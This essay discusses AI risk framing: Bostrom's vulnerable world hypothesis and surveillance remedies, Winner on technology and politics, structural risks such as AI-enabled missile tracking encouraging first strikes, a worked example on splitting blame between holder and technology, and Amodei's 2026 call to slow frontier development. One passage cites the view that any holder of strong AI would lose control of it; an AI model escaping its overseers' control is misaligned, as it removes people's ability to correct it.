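| 0 | Everyone overlooks a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A superintelligence that its builders wrongly think is safe |

If making a nuclear bomb were easy, the number of people able to do it would matter more than which government had the idea first. Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon in a given year. If 1,000 people could make it, the chance of an attack that year would be about 0.1%. If 10 million could, there would be about ten attacks on average. Kim Jong Un seems to want to stay in power, so he is probably not among the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Keeping AI from North Korea would therefore do little to reduce this danger, while preventing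 a dangerous model from being released as a free download would do more.

Bostrom's distinction between an overlooked risk and a bad incentive also applies to the race to build AI. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that testing the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that ruling it out would have taken ten more years. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the world had then ended, Bostrom would blame the strategic situation more than bad luck. A company is in the same position if it builds a system it considers risky because a competitor will otherwise build it.

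In his reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. The trial in which AI gave novices little clear help in the laboratory fits his scepticism, at least for models from mid-2025. Still, statistics on bombing up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima, so a flat trend is only limited reassurance. Because past data can miss such jumps, Bostrom's hypothesis is also hard to test.

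The more serious objection is to the remedy. Bostrom thinks the world would need constant, real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere, to be safe from easy mass destruction in general. In some scenarios, this surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology. Whoever ran the system could find every dissident, journalist and rival politician, and might be impossible to remove. Part of Mali's surveillance system already lacks a warrant check.

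Bostrom answers that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. They might, but they would have to take a government's word that it was necessary. His narrower proposals are easier to defend. He suggests background checks in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs their own machine. The equivalent for AI would be to restrict only the models most useful for making a virus.

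Global surveillance would also bring back the question of control, because people who fear a technology no matter who has it would then have to trust whoever runs the surveillance system.

### How technology shapes politics

Winner (1980) argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that a technology can arrange power and authority before anyone decides how to use it. Sometimes this is deliberate. In the 1880s the Chicago manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost, because he wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, when the union was gone.

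Technologies often benefit some people at the expense of others without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, some 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Langdon Winner doesn't think anyone intended this.

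Winner's bolder claim is that some technologies require a particular kind of politics. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command, whether its owner is a democracy or a dictatorship. Winner also feared that reactors fuelled with plutonium would push any government, democratic or not, towards background checks, wiretaps and informers, because a thief could turn the fuel into a weapon.

If stolen weights could help someone make a catastrophic weapon, governments might want to watch AI engineers much as Winner expected them to watch workers in the plutonium industry. Anthropic's identity checks are a mild version of this monitoring.

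AI doesn't require one political arrangement, though. Training a leading model favours large companies and rich states, while open-weight models spread power more widely. Developers and governments can still choose between these arrangements. Winner would want them to choose carefully and soon, because he thinks people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it is new, before investment and habit fix its form.

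### Crises in which each side fears the other's AI

The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) apply a similar idea to AI and war in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argue that dividing the dangers into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risks, which come from the situation people are in. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, yet they may have helped turn a crisis into the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

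Nuclear deterrence could fail in a similar way. It depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helps a country find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival may fear losing its weapons and fire first.

A simple model shows how AI that can locate missiles could give even a cautious government a reason to strike first. Suppose the government expects 100 units of damage if its rival strikes first, 60 from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and none if neither side attacks. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability p, its expected damage from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better only if p is above 60%. Now suppose AI finds most of the rival's missiles, and the expected damage from retaliation falls to 20. The threshold falls to 20%, so a government that puts p at 30% would have waited before but now has a reason to attack. The rival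 can do the same calculation and raise its own estimate of the chance that it will be attacked.

Kim Sang-bae worries that South Korea's lead in AI could make the North strike first. This could happen even if neither government had become more hostile and the AI worked as its designers intended and took no part in the fighting.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that leaders may refuse to start a nuclear war whatever the numbers are, or may doubt that the AI has found every missile. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is. They see a similar danger in hacking, where governments may break into one another's networks early for fear of being too late.

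Structural explanations can also excuse people too easily. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had turned off its emergency braking. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Even under that pressure, people chose to turn off the brake. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, rejects that idea when an AI agent does harm, comparing the case to a dog bite, for which the owner is responsible.

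A country can hold Uber responsible and also change the incentives that will tempt the next company. This is harder between governments, because no world authority can make both sides slow down. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree on limits.

### Why "which one is to blame?" can lack an answer

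It may be impossible to divide the danger between the holder and the technology, say 30% for one and 70% for the other. A hypothetical example, with numbers in units of expected harm, shows why.

| | Cautious holder | Hostile holder |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 1 | 3 |
| Strong AI | 10 | 60 |

Going from weak AI with a cautious holder to strong AI with a hostile one raises the expected harm by 59. Changing only the holder adds 2, and changing only the technology adds 9. That leaves 48, which appears only when both change:

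59 = 2 + 9 + 48

Both sides can claim the 48. If the hostile holder comes first and the strong AI second, the AI seems to add 57 of the 59. In the opposite order, the AI adds 9 and the holder seems to add 50. Splitting the 48 evenly would give 26 to the holder and 33 to the technology, but that split is only a convention, because the 48 depends on both together, as a rectangle's area depends on both its width and its height.

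Replacing the hostile holder with a cautious one reduces the expected harm from 60 to 10, while replacing strong AI with weak AI instead reduces it to 3. The better policy also depends on which change is possible and what it would cost.

The rival claims are partly different guesses at the figure for strong AI with a cautious holder. Someone who thinks AI is a neutral tool might put it at 1, the same as for weak AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it as high as the figure for a hostile holder, because they expect either holder to lose control of the AI. In that case the technology alone would account for the whole rise of 59, and replacing the holder would achieve nothing.

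### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps to build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". He had already complained in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to the news agency ANI, the September essay proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide.

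Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. OpenAI has since given researchers from four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal systems. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, Inc. Russia reports.

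The standard reply is that slowing down helps competitors who keep going. If American companies pause and Chinese ones continue, China gains ground, and the most careful developers lose their influence over how the technology turns out. Amodei himself made much the same argument in January, when he saw no realistic alternative to racing. The reply is weak against outside evaluators, who need not delay a company much, but much stronger against a coordinated slowdown, which a single large company could undermine. ETV Bharat reported that within days of the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown.

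How much a slowdown would help China depends partly on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose a Chinese developer makes half its progress by copying and half by its own research, and American companies halve their pace. The Chinese developer's copying would also slow by half, so its overall pace would fall by a quarter. China would still catch up, but the whole world, including North Korea and Iran, would get more powerful models later. Someone who fears losing control of the technology might accept that trade, though someone who mainly fears losing to China would call it a bad one.

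Amodei would also use export controls to reduce what America would lose by slowing down. In January he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right about the chips, America could use some of its lead for safety work without losing all of it. But leaders in Beijing might be less willing to join a global agreement with a country that was holding them back in the meantime.

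OpenAI slowed down on its own after the Hugging Face attack. It paused one kind of training for models it planned to release, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. OpenAI says this came "at significant cost". The pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for China to do the same, though a few weeks is too short to show whether a rival would overtake a company that stopped for longer.
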